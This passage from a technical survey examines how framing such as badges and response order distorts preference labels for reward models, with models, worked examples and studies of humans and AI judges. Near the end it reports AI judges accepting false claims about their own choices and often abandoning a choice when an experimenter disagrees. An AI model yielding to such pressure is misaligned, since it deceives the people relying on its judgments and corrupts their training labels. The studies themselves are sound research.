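The boost is 0.25 for both a and b. (The proof in Cheung and Masatlioglu's appendix omits the final subtraction, which the main text includes.) By Proposition 3, the only other weights and boosts that fit are these same ones all multiplied by the same positive number.

Proposition 5 shows that a lab can put badges on several responses at once. Write p(F, G) for the combined share of the responses in F when the framed set is G. For any response x in F,

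v(x) = p(x, F) × [1 − p(F, ∅)] / [1 − p(F, F)] − p(x, ∅).

Every response needs a badge on at least one display, and each display with badges must include at least one response without a badge for comparison. A lab with ten responses would need only three displays: one without badges, one with badges on five responses, and one with badges on the other five.

The weights also predict the shares on displays that the lab hasn't tried. If all three responses in the example have badges, their weights are 0.75, 0.55 and 1.20, so the predicted shares are 30%, 22% and 48%, and response c moves from last to first. Under F-Luce, putting a badge on every response cancels the badge's effect only when the boosts are proportional to the weights without badges. If every response had the same boost of 1.00, badges on all three would bring the shares closer together, to 37.5%, 32.5% and 30%.

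### What the assumption buys, and how it could be false

F-Luce gives every response the score required for a reward model, with the effect of the badge removed. In the example, a scores 0.51 above b, and b scores 0.41 above c. A badge would add 1.79 to c's score, enough to put it above both.

The shares in the two-response table are consistent with FRUM but not with F-Luce. With only two responses, Strong Luce-IIA imposes no restriction, because any change of display alters the status of at least one of them. Cheung and Masatlioglu give an extra condition for this case, which in effect requires a badge on a to multiply the odds of choosing a by the same factor whether or not b has a badge. The shares violate this condition. A badge on a raises those odds from 1.5 to 2.33 when b has no badge, a factor of about 1.6, and from 0.11 to 0.67 when b has one, a factor of 6.

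If a lab tried every display except the one with badges on both responses, the recovery formula would give boosts of 0.33 for a and 5.00 for b, which fit those three displays perfectly. These boosts predict that 15% of raters will choose a when both responses have badges, but in the table 40% do. The lab would have no way of noticing this error.

The formula is also sensitive to sampling error when nearly all raters choose the badged option. The boost of 5.00 comes from a share of 90%. With 100 raters on that display, the standard error is 3 percentage points, and a share of 87% or 93% would have given a boost of 3.6 or 7.6.

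Similar responses are another problem. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and the cat lovers don't mind which word they get, so the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. Suppose a badge on "feline" persuades most of those who chose "cat" to switch, but no dog lovers. The shares become 50%, 5% and 45%. The ratio of "dog" to "cat" has gone from 2 to 10, which violates Strong Luce-IIA. FRUM still fits these raters easily, because the badge only has to tip a near-tie between two words for the same thing.

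Xu and colleagues show that errors of this kind can reverse a reward model's ranking. They trained a model on choices from sets of four responses, one written by GPT-3.5 and three by GPT-4. It gave the GPT-3.5 responses higher scores, even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. If 70% of raters want a GPT-4 response and divide evenly among the three, each gets about 23%, and the single GPT-3.5 response wins with 30%. Comparing responses in pairs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, with the standard way of learning rewards from comparisons, adding near-copies to the set of responses can change the fitted scores substantially.

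Even if F-Luce fits every display perfectly, its scores may not show how raters compare the responses below the top one. In the three-response example, b's weight is 0.30 and c's is 0.20, so a reward model would predict that 60% of raters prefer b to c. But half of the raters chose a when there were no badges, and, as Proposition 1 implies, no arrangement of badges reveals how they rank b and c. If they all prefer b, b beats c by 80% to 20%, but if they all prefer c, c beats b by 70% to 30%. Each of the eight displays would produce the same results in either case. To find out how these raters rank b and c, the lab would have to show them the two responses without a.

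## What can be recovered when a rater compares two responses in one order or the other?

When the frame is being shown first, the displays "both" and "neither" never occur, so a lab that studies order can observe only two of the four shares.

The result below is what remains of Theorem 2. This result and the calculations that build on it follow from the theorem, but are not quoted from Cheung and Masatlioglu.

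### One inequality

For two responses, the theorem requires eight values of q and y to be zero or more. Four of them are plain shares of choices, which can't be negative anyway. The other four are:

q(a, {a}) = p(a, {a}) − p(a, {a, b})

q(b, {b}) = p(a, {a, b}) − p(a, {b})

y(a, ∅) = p(a, ∅) − p(a, {b})

y(b, ∅) = p(a, {a}) − p(a, ∅)

Each of the two missing shares, p(a, {a, b}) and p(a, ∅), therefore has to lie between p(a, {b}) and p(a, {a}). Suitable values exist whenever

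p(a, {a}) ≥ p(a, {b}).

The only test is whether raters choose a at least as often when a comes first as when b does. Equivalently, the first response must win at least half the time, averaged over the two orders. In the running example, a wins 70% of the time when it comes first and b wins 90% of the time when it does, so the average is 80% and the shares pass.

The test is very weak for a single pair, because a pair that fails it will pass if we call last position the frame instead. One pair therefore can't refute the model unless the lab has decided in advance which position raters favour. Many pairs together can refute it, because the model requires raters to favour the same position in every pair. If raters lean toward the first of two short responses but toward the last of two long ones, the model fails whichever position we call the frame.

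### Who follows the order

The four types of frame-follower differ only in what they would choose on the missing displays, so the data can tell just three groups apart:

| Group | a first | b first | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent choosers of a | a | a | 10% |
| Consistent choosers of b | b | b | 30% |
| Frame-followers | a | b | 60% |

These shares are the same as in the badge version of the example, because calculating them requires only the two displays possible here, one for each order of the responses.

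Now suppose the lab wants the unframed share, which is the share of raters who value a more than b when neither gets the boost from coming first. All the consistent choosers of a belong in it, because they prefer a in second place to b in first place, and b is worth at least as much in first place as it is without the boost. By the same reasoning, none of the consistent choosers of b belong. The frame-followers may or may not belong, because their choices show only that the boost is large enough to outweigh any preference they have between a and b. So the unframed share can be anything from 10% to 70%.

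A reward model's score for a could be anywhere from 2.20 below its score for b to 0.85 above it. Collecting more labels would make the estimates of the 10% and the 70% more precise but would not narrow the gap between them.

For other pairs, the range may be enough to show which response most raters prefer. If a wins 80% of the time when shown first and 60% when shown second, the unframed share lies between 60% and 80%, so most raters prefer a. Under the model, order leaves the majority's preference in doubt only when it changes which response wins.

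### Goldin and Reck's four assumptions

Two economists reached the same three groups without assuming a utility function. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, considered people who choose between two options under one of two frames, when each person makes only one choice. They rely on four assumptions, given here as they would apply to the order of responses:

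- *Frame separability*: which response a rater really prefers doesn't depend on the order.
- *Frame exogeneity*: the order a rater sees is unrelated to how that rater would choose in either order. Randomising the order guarantees this.
- *The consistency principle*: a rater who would choose the same response in both orders prefers that response.
- *Frame monotonicity*: if the order changes raters' choices, it moves them all in the same direction.

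Under monotonicity, anyone who chooses the second response must be a consistent chooser. Under exogeneity, the raters who see each order are a fair sample of all raters. So 10% of the population consistently choose a and 30% consistently choose b. Consistent choosers therefore make up 40% of the population, and 10/40 = 25% of them prefer a. We can learn this without knowing whether any particular rater who chose the first response is consistent.

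The frame-dependent random utility model includes three of these assumptions if "prefers" means "gives a higher unframed utility to". Goldin and Reck use preference more broadly, to mean how well each option serves the person's own objectives. In that sense, the consistency principle can fail, because a rater misled by a confident tone will choose the more confident response in both orders, even if the other would serve them better.

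The four assumptions give no information about what the frame-followers prefer, because these raters' labels would be exactly the same whether they preferred a or b. If s is the share of frame-followers who prefer a, then

share of all raters who prefer a = 0.10 + 0.60 × s,

and s can be anything from 0 to 1. This is the same range as before, 10% to 70%. Any method that produces a single number has to supply a value for s.

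### Five ways to fill the gap

| Method | What it assumes about order | Frame-followers who prefer a | All raters who prefer a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the consistent choosers' preferences to everyone | Following the order is unrelated to preference | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Average the two orders | Frame-followers are evenly split | 30 of 60 | 40% |
| Bradley–Terry with an order term | First place multiplies the odds of either response by the same factor | 24 of 60 | 34% |
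| F-Luce, constant boost | First place adds the same weight to either response | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| F-Luce, proportional boost | First place multiplies the weight of either response by the same factor | 24 of 60 | 34% |

Under the assumption that Goldin and Reck call consistency independence, frame-followers have the same preferences as everyone else. A quarter of the 60 frame-followers then prefer a, and adding these 15 to the 10 who consistently choose a gives 25%.

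The average of 70% and 10% is 40%. A lab that randomises the order and pools its labels gets this average, whether or not it intends to. Every frame-follower chooses a in one order and b in the other, so averaging counts half of them for a and half for b, which pulls the result toward 50%. Goldin and Reck point out that randomising the wording of a referendum would pull the vote toward 50% in the same way, which could change the outcome if the measure needed a supermajority.

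Averaging the shares from the two orders is exactly right under a model that Beaver and Gokhale proposed in 1975. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* gives the probability of choosing a as (π_a + δ)/(π_a + π_b) when a comes first and (π_a − δ)/(π_a + π_b) when b does. If the weights π_a and π_b add up to 1, shares of 0.70 and 0.10 give π_a = 0.40, which is their average, and δ = 0.30. The order therefore moves the share up or down by a fixed 30 percentage points.

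*Bradley–Terry with an order term.* Davidson and Beaver replaced that addition with a multiplication in 1977. As Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions*, set out their model, the probability of choosing a when it comes first is

γπ_a / (γπ_a + π_b),

where γ is the advantage of coming first and is the same for every item. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes the same model as a shift in log-odds. In the notation of reward models, the log-odds of choosing a are

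r(a) − r(b) + k if a comes first, and r(a) − r(b) − k if b does.

In the example, the log-odds are 0.85 and −2.20. The score difference is their midpoint, −0.67, which corresponds to a share of 34%, and k is half the distance between the two log-odds, 1.52.

Suppose F-Luce adds the same constant boost to whichever response comes first, a or b. The total weight, T, is then the same in both orders. When b comes first, a has 10% of the total, so u(a) = 0.1T. When a comes first, b has 30%, so u(b) = 0.3T. The boost accounts for the remaining 0.6T. Without the boost, a's share is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 25%.

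In F-Luce with a proportional boost, the boost is λ times a response's weight, so coming first multiplies either response's weight by 1 + λ. This is Davidson and Beaver's model with γ = 1 + λ, so the answer is again 34%, with γ = 4.58.

Cheung and Masatlioglu present the constant and proportional boosts as special cases of F-Luce. If the boosts to a and b are unrestricted, F-Luce can fit the two shares with any unframed share from 10% to 70%, so for a single pair it narrows the range no further than the more general model does.

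The 25% and 34% figures differ because they rest on different assumptions about the frame-followers. With a constant boost, the shares are the same as if 60% of raters took the first response regardless of content and a quarter of the others chose a. The order term fits a population in which every rater has a preference and coming first is worth 1.52 units. Raters whose preference is stronger than that choose consistently, and the rest follow the order. In this example weak preferences are more evenly divided than strong ones, so 24 of the 60 frame-followers (40%) prefer a, compared with 25% of the consistent choosers.

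All five methods rank b ahead. They always produce the same ranking, because each ranks a ahead exactly when a's shares in the two orders add up to more than 100%. They also give nearly the same number when the order effect is small. If a won 60% of the time when first and 50% when second, they would all give 55% or 56%. When the effect is as large as in the example, the lab needs evidence about the frame-followers, which none of the five methods provides.

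### Finding out about the frame-followers

Goldin and Reck reduce the problem to one unknown, which is the covariance between preferring a and being consistent:

share of all raters who prefer a = share of consistent choosers who prefer a − covariance / share of raters who are consistent.

A covariance of zero gives 25%. A covariance of −0.06 gives 0.25 + 0.06/0.40 = 40%, the same as averaging. There are two proposed ways to learn more about the covariance.

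One is to compare raters who are alike in other respects. Suppose half of the raters are careful and half are hurried, and the lab knows which are which:

| Raters | Choose a when a is first | Choose a when b is first | Consistent | Consistent choosers who prefer a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 10% | 60% | 17% |
| Hurried | 90% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Everyone | 70% | 10% | 40% | 25% |

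The figure of 25% comes mostly from careful raters, who make up three quarters of the consistent choosers but only half of the population. If frame-followers have the same preferences as consistent choosers within both the hurried and careful groups, the figure for the whole population is the average of 17% and 50%, or 33%. Goldin and Reck call this assumption conditional consistency independence. It is more believable than the unconditional version, but it still fails if the preferences of frame-followers and consistent choosers differ within either group.

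The other way is to change how easily raters are swayed. Goldin and Reck use the term decision quality instrument for anything that does this without changing what people prefer, such as time pressure. Suppose a lab gives some randomly chosen raters twice as long, and they choose a 60% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second. Consistent choosers now make up 20% + 40% = 60% of raters. Of the 20 in every 100 who have become consistent, 10 prefer a. This 50% share is twice the share among those who were already consistent, so consistency independence looks wrong in this case. The extra time also narrows the range for the share of all raters who prefer a to between 20% and 60%.

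These conclusions require that the extra time makes nobody less consistent and doesn't change which response anyone prefers. The second condition is hard to accept for long responses, because a rater with more time may find a mistake near the end of one response and come to prefer the other.

### Pension enrolment

Goldin and Reck applied their method to 9,887 employees of a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees joined the pension plan only if they signed up. After that, the firm enrolled them unless they opted out. Nobody randomised the policy, so exogeneity requires that employees hired before and after the change were alike. Their recorded characteristics were similar.

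Under the opt-in policy 49.1% of employees enrolled, and under the opt-out policy 85.9% did. The 49.1% chose to enrol against the default, and the 14.1% who opted out under the later policy also chose against it. Consistent choosers therefore make up 63.2% of employees, and 49.1/63.2 = 77.7% of them prefer to be enrolled. What follows for all employees depends on what else we assume:

| Assumptions | Employees who prefer enrolment |
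|---|---|
| The first three, without monotonicity | at least 35.0% |
| All four | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| All four, and consistent choosers are at least as likely as others to prefer enrolment | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| All four, and consistency independence | 77.7% |
| All four, and consistency independence among employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| All four, and employees follow the default when little is at stake for them | 69.2% |

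The data are evidence against plain consistency independence. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000, and among consistent choosers, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. The third row of the table is therefore a reasonable compromise for someone who doubts the more precise estimates.

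The last row treats people who follow the default as having weak preferences, much as the order term does. It implies that only 56% of them prefer enrolment. From the two overall enrolment rates, Bradley–Terry with an order term would give 71% and simple averaging 67.5%.

Goldin and Reck could also check their estimates against later behaviour. Employees could keep the employer's contributions only if they stayed for two years, so those who expected to leave sooner had less reason to enrol. The groups with the weakest estimated preference for enrolment were the ones whose members most often left within two years. Differences in the share who stayed were associated with more than 90% of the variation in estimated preference between groups. Preference labels rarely come with a later outcome of this kind.

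Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, published the work in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

### If some raters favour the last response

Monotonicity is the assumption most likely to fail when the frame is an order. One rater may settle on the first response and skim the second, while another has the last response freshest in mind. Goldin and Reck call people who go against the frame in this way frame-defiers. In the running example, any number of them up to 10 in 100 would produce exactly the same shares:

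| Pick the last response | Always choose a | Always choose b | Pick the first response | Consistent choosers who prefer a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 65 | 17% |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 70 | 0% |

In the last row, everyone who chooses a when b comes first does so because a is last, and no rater chooses a consistently. The method's estimate of the share of consistent choosers who prefer a would still be 25%. Frame-defiers add equally to the apparent consistent choosers of a and of b, so the error always moves the estimate toward 50%. The method therefore gives the right majority among consistent choosers but understates its size. The possible range for the share of all raters who prefer a widens from 10–70% to 0–80%.

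The one inequality doesn't detect frame-defiers either. The share choosing a when it comes first, minus the share choosing it when it comes last, equals the share of raters who always pick the first response minus the share who always pick the last. The test therefore fails only if the second group is larger, and if the groups are the same size, order appears to have no effect. Suppose a wins 60% of the time in both orders. Order may not affect anyone, but the same result would occur if 20 raters in 100 always chose a, 40 always picked the first response and 40 always picked the last. If the 80 who choose by position all prefer b, a wins a clear majority in both orders although only 20% of raters prefer it. Goldin and Reck call this possibility surprising.

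Comparing subgroups provides a partial check on monotonicity. In the pension data, enrolment was higher under the opt-out policy in every group of employees, as monotonicity requires. If the last response won more often for a group of raters or a group of similar prompts, that would be evidence against monotonicity. Asking the same raters in both orders would reveal frame-defiers directly, although Goldin and Reck caution that seeing one frame first may affect the choice under the other.

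### What other pairs add

For a single pair, the Bradley–Terry model with an order term always fits, because it has two parameters to fit two observed shares. With many pairs, a single order term may not fit them all. Glickman tested whether the effect is constant in chess, where white moves first. In 24,888 US Open games between 2006 and 2019, white's advantage rose slightly with the players' strength. When evenly matched players of average strength met, white won an estimated 54.5% of the games that weren't drawn, compared with 55.4% for evenly matched strong players, so a single order term would cause little error there. Butler and Whelan warn that a single order effect often seems to fit only because there are too few data to show that each item needs its own.

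They describe a simple way to give each item its own effect, which is to treat "team i at home" and "team i on the road" as two separate teams. Applied to responses, this is F-Luce with unrestricted boosts. It gave no single answer for a and b alone, but a third response changes that. Suppose the lab also compares each of them with c, and c comes first both times:

| Comparison | Choose c | Choose the other response |
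|---|---|---|
| c first, a second | 75% | 25% |
| c first, b second | 30% | 70% |

Here a and b each appear second, against the same opponent. The odds of choosing a are 1/3 and the odds of choosing b are 7/3, so a has one seventh of b's unframed weight. Under F-Luce, the unframed share for a over b is therefore 1/8, or 12.5%, which is well below all five earlier estimates. These labels are also inconsistent with a single order term, because with γ the same for every response, the original pair implied that a has about half of b's weight rather than one seventh.

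The more general model, FRUM, makes no assumption about weights, but it can use the same comparison if each rater's utilities and boosts stay the same from pair to pair. Out of 100 raters, 70 choose b over c and 25 choose a over c, so at least 45 would choose b over c but not a over c. These raters value b in second place more than c in first place, and c in first place more than a in second place. They therefore prefer b to a when neither has the boost, so at most 55 raters can prefer a. This narrows the range for a over b from 10–70% to 10–55%.

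This is an instance of a general condition on rankings. For any three responses, the unframed shares of raters who prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a must add up to between 1 and 2. Every ranking satisfies one or two of these preferences, because satisfying all three or none would be circular. If only 20% prefer a to b and only 20% prefer b to c, at least 60% must prefer c to a. In the calculation above, "c in first place" took the role of c. The shares were 0.70 for b over c and 0.75 for c over a, so the share for a over b can be at most 0.55.

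When c is used in first place, the lab observes two of the three shares. If all three are unframed, the lab has only a range for each. The condition then rules out some combinations, such as 70% for all three, but can't narrow any single range. Raters who choose b over c when c is first, and c over a when a is first, would also choose b over a when a is first, so the range for a and b already accounts for them.

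Larger sets of responses bring further conditions on pairwise shares. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, report that the full set is known only for up to seven options, and that eight options need at least 488,602,996 inequalities. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) cites a proof by Fishburn and Falmagne that no finite set of simple conditions is enough for every number of options.

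A computer can still check a given set of labels without a list. Chang and colleagues' fastest method for pairwise data handles up to 35 options on a desktop computer with a 32-gigabyte graphics card. They also show how to require that one option always rank above another, as FRUM requires of the framed and unframed versions of a response. Each response counts as two options, so a lab could test about 17 responses to the same prompt.

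## How far do order, wording and endorsement move the labels of people and AI judges?

The five methods of correcting for order disagree widely only when order determines many raters' choices. How serious a problem a display causes therefore depends largely on how often it changes a label.

### Order effects in AI judges

AI judges are the easiest raters to test because researchers can run a judge on a pair of responses, swap their order, and run it again with no memory of the first run. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (*PRIMEAPE*, 2026) did this with twelve language models. The models compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each criterion, they could choose A, B or a tie.

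On average, the judges picked the first response in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second response in both orders in 4.2%. They gave the same verdict both times in 64.8%. In the remaining 16% or so, a tie in one order became a preference in the other. These averages cover very different judges:

| Judge | First response wins both times | Second response wins both times | Same verdict both times |
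|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 7.5% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |

The order of the responses determines the winner in about 3% of comparisons for Gemini-2.5-Pro, so it hardly matters how a lab corrects for it, but in about half for Qwen2.5-7B. The table leaves out the 40% of comparisons in which Qwen2.5-7B didn't give a usable answer in both orders. Unlike most of the other judges, GPT-5 leans toward the second response. All these judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

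The size of the effect also depends on the question. Mikhailov and colleagues measure the effect as the share of verdicts for the first response minus the share for the second. This difference averages 0.20 for relevance and 0.06 for naturalness. It is about 0.20 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, but under 0.10 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. The researchers warn against attributing the differences between languages to language alone, because the tasks and the models that wrote the responses also differ. Whatever the cause, a correction estimated on one criterion or set of prompts may be wrong for another.

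### When an order effect looks like accuracy

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, shows how a large order effect can go unnoticed. The judge is a small network that reads a language model's internal activity as the model processes two replies, then outputs a score. A positive score means it picks the first reply. An earlier version of the paper reported that the network picked the reply people preferred 95.2% of the time, but the preferred reply always came first in that test. When Kirin repeated the test on 8,552 pairs, the network was right 94.9% of the time with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second.

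Write s(c, r) for the score when the preferred reply c comes first and the rejected reply r comes second. Kirin splits the score into two parts:

content part = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order part = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

This is the same arithmetic as in the Bradley–Terry model with an order term. The content part corresponds to the difference between the two replies' scores, and the order part corresponds to k, except that k can differ from pair to pair. On average, the order part was 1.5 times as large as the content part. Using the content part alone, the network picked the preferred reply in 64.7% of pairs. A test with the order chosen at random would have given 57%, which is too low for the same reason that averaging two orders pulls a share toward 50%.

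Because the network outputs a score and not only a verdict, we can also look at the cases in which it followed the order, which ordinary labels don't allow. The network picked the first reply in both orders in 75.8% of pairs. Combining this with Kirin's accuracy figures gives the following breakdown:

| What the network picked | Share of pairs | Content part favours the reply people preferred |
|---|---|---|
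| The same reply in both orders | 24% | 79% |
| The first reply in both orders | 76% | 60% |

Consistency independence assumes that frame-followers have the same preferences as everyone else. If that were true here, the last two figures would be equal, but they are 19 points apart. The order-following cases are closer to an even split, as the Bradley–Terry model with an order term predicts. The choice of assumption can therefore matter a great deal, but we can't tell from these pairs which assumption suits human raters, because one network judged them all, rather than a population of people.

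The network saw its training pairs in random order but still developed a strong lean toward the first reply. This lean peaked after the second of five passes through the data and had vanished by the fourth, while accuracy on content rose only slightly, from 63.7% to 65.3%. Kirin had also run an early check, swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The scores before and after the swap had a correlation of −0.94, but this couldn't rule out a constant lean toward the first reply, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation.

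Shuffling worked better for Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who report in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that it greatly reduced position bias in their judge, a language model that compares two responses against a list of criteria. They still ask the judge about each pair in both orders. To build a training set, they keep only the pairs on which the two verdicts agree. To reward a model during training, they average the two verdicts, so a response that wins in only one order gets half a point.

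When a verdict follows the order of the replies, discarding the pair treats the verdict as worthless, and scoring it as half a point treats it as an even split. Either would lose some information from Kirin's network, because its content part still favored the preferred reply in 60% of those pairs. This information isn't available from a judge that outputs only "A" or "B".

### Order effects in people

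Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a 1970s demonstration in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and many described differences in quality that did not exist.

Since the stockings were identical, only position can explain the result. But when items are identical, even the smallest boost decides the choice, so the experiment doesn't show how often position would outweigh a real difference between two answers.

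Wu's own experiment with AI responses could help to show whether position affects people's choices, but Wu designed it for another purpose and doesn't report how often the left-hand response won. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses side by side, with left and right assigned at random. If position made no difference, the left-hand response should have won about half of the 1,000 choices, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a five-point preference for either side would have been visible.

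The human labels in PRIMEAPE are only weak evidence of an order effect. Excluding ties, annotators preferred response A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. If responses had been labelled A or B at random, this would mean that at least 16% to 28% of raters chose A because of the order. But if some AI models' responses were usually labelled A, those models may simply have written better answers. Only one annotator labelled each comparison, so there are no labels from the reverse order to check against.

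### Changing the question

Randomised experiments have tested how wording affects people's labels, although the people were judging a driving game and not text. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught players the rules of a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Players then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers therefore knew what the players were supposed to value, which nobody knows about people who rate chatbot answers.

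Two natural ways to compare such paths are to count the points earned along each and to measure how far each departs from the best possible play. A path that collects coins while heading away from the destination can earn more points than another and still be poor play.

One group of nine players answered the question "Which path do you prefer?" A second group of nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which favours counting points. A third group of nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which favours good play. The outcomes question shifted choices toward the points rule by a small but statistically significant amount, but the decision-making question produced no significant shift.

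The researchers then repeated the experiment with ten people per group and an element of chance in the game. Neither of the two leading questions significantly shifted choices toward the rule it was meant to favour, but one of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly shifted choices toward a different rule. All these tests probably overstate how certain the results are, because they treat each label as a separate observation even though only nine or ten people produced the labels in each group.

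The shifts were surprisingly small, because the leading questions differ in meaning from the neutral one, and a player who took "immediate outcomes" literally should have counted points every time. Many players apparently compared the paths in much the same way whichever question they were asked. A lab that rewrites its instructions to raters may likewise change the labels less than it expects.

Training had a clearer effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught groups of ten players one of the two rules, with worked examples and practice, and the players' choices moved significantly toward the rule they had learned. Other players trained in the driving game and then judged paths in a new game with a spaceship. Of these, only the players taught the points rule shifted toward the rule they had learned. Those taught the harder rule, about good play, found it more difficult to concentrate, and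 the researchers suspect they were tired.

Treiman and others, cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, found that people also often change their answers when they believe the answers will train an AI system. Some override their own judgment to teach the system a norm they approve of.

### Two wordings of the same request

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for wording effects in PluriHarms, an existing dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The researchers used a measure of text similarity to find seven pairs of similar requests, and one researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. There were 281 cases in which someone had rated both requests in an equivalent pair, and in 16.7% of them the two ratings were more than 30 points apart.

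| Topic of the two requests | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The average rating shifts clearly only for the two reactor requests. One mentions ignoring alarms, and the other mentions suppressing the automatic shutdown. A rater could reasonably think one is more dangerous than the other, in which case the shift would reflect a difference in what was requested.

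For the requests about the app, more than a fifth of raters changed their rating by over 30 points, but the average barely moved, so increases and decreases must have cancelled out. Either the wording affected different people in opposite ways, or many of these ratings would have changed about as much if people had rated the same request twice. PluriHarms contains no such repeats, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

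A second dataset, PRISM, does contain repeats, and they show that ratings can change a great deal without any change of wording. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave the same reply scores at least 15 points apart. They found these cases by searching for disagreements, so the number doesn't tell us how common such changes are. (Whether answers this unstable are preferences at all is a separate question.)

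Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by comparing how widely each rater's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how widely they varied across random sets of prompts. By this measure, someone who gives a mild prompt a low score and a severe one a high score looks inconsistent, so the reversals are not evidence about the effect of wording.

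The half of the raters with less variation also rated harm 13 points higher on average than the other half, so keeping only their ratings makes the verdicts stricter. That is a good reason to care about who the raters are, but it doesn't show that the wording or the display changed anyone's rating.

Mikhailov and colleagues gave AI judges three versions of the instructions, which differed in wording and output format, and ranked the judges under each version by how well they matched human labels. The same judge came first under all three versions in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. Asking about the five criteria separately rather than all at once made little difference on average, unless the judges also had to write out their reasons, in which case separate questions lowered every judge's agreement with people. A lab that chooses its AI judge using one set of instructions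 might well have chosen a different judge using another.

### Swapping a choice after it is made

Wu's experiment mainly tested whether raters notice when someone swaps their choice. On four of each person's 20 trials, the page where raters justified their choice showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The chosen response was no longer on the screen. Raters pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, or 9%.

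In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The rater chose a response that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The justification page instead showed a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

That example is not typical. Wu used language models to work out which response each justification described, and then checked their classifications:

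| Justification | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Points out the swap | 9.0% |
| Describes the response that the rater had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Describes the swapped-in response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

In over a third of cases, then, raters still gave reasons for their original choice, even though they were shown the other response. Some may have remembered the response they chose and not read the other one closely. The 91% who didn't object therefore include many people whose choice had a basis in the text.

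Wu's result shows that raters often have a poor grasp of what they chose and why. This is a problem for labs that use written justifications to check their labels, because a fluent justification can describe a response that the rater rejected. Wu takes the result as a sign that the way labs collect labels shapes the preferences they record, but the swap came after the rater had chosen, so it could not have changed that label. Neither this experiment nor Wu's separate one with deliberately corrupted training labels measures how often order or a badge changes a choice.

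Wu then ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges. Each judge compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. The experimenter then calmly thanked it for choosing the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the judges went along with the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%.

The AI judges had an advantage over the people, since their original answer and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter and no reasons, four judges became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. Six judges still caught nearly all the false statements. Some judges seem to depend on the text of their earlier reasons, while others can presumably compare the two responses again.

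Wu also reports that judges were easier to mislead when their preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label, and a judge can be quite certain while disagreeing with people. This finding therefore provides little evidence about whether near-ties are easier to reverse.

### Endorsement

In another condition, the experimenter correctly recalled the judge's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the judge should reconsider. A coding error invalidated this condition for two of Wu's fifteen judges. Among the other thirteen, the median judge abandoned its choice 91.4% of the time. Judges that nearly always corrected a false statement about their choice would still abandon that choice when someone disagreed with it.

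This effect is far larger than the order effects in PRIMEAPE. If we treat the experimenter's opinion as the frame, the median judge is a frame-follower on about nine pairs in ten. Labels collected this way would mostly record the experimenter's opinion. But this condition is more forceful than a "recommended" badge, because the experimenter gave the opinion after the judge had chosen, addressed it to the judge and asked for a second answer. A badge already on the screen when the judge first reads the responses might have much less influence.

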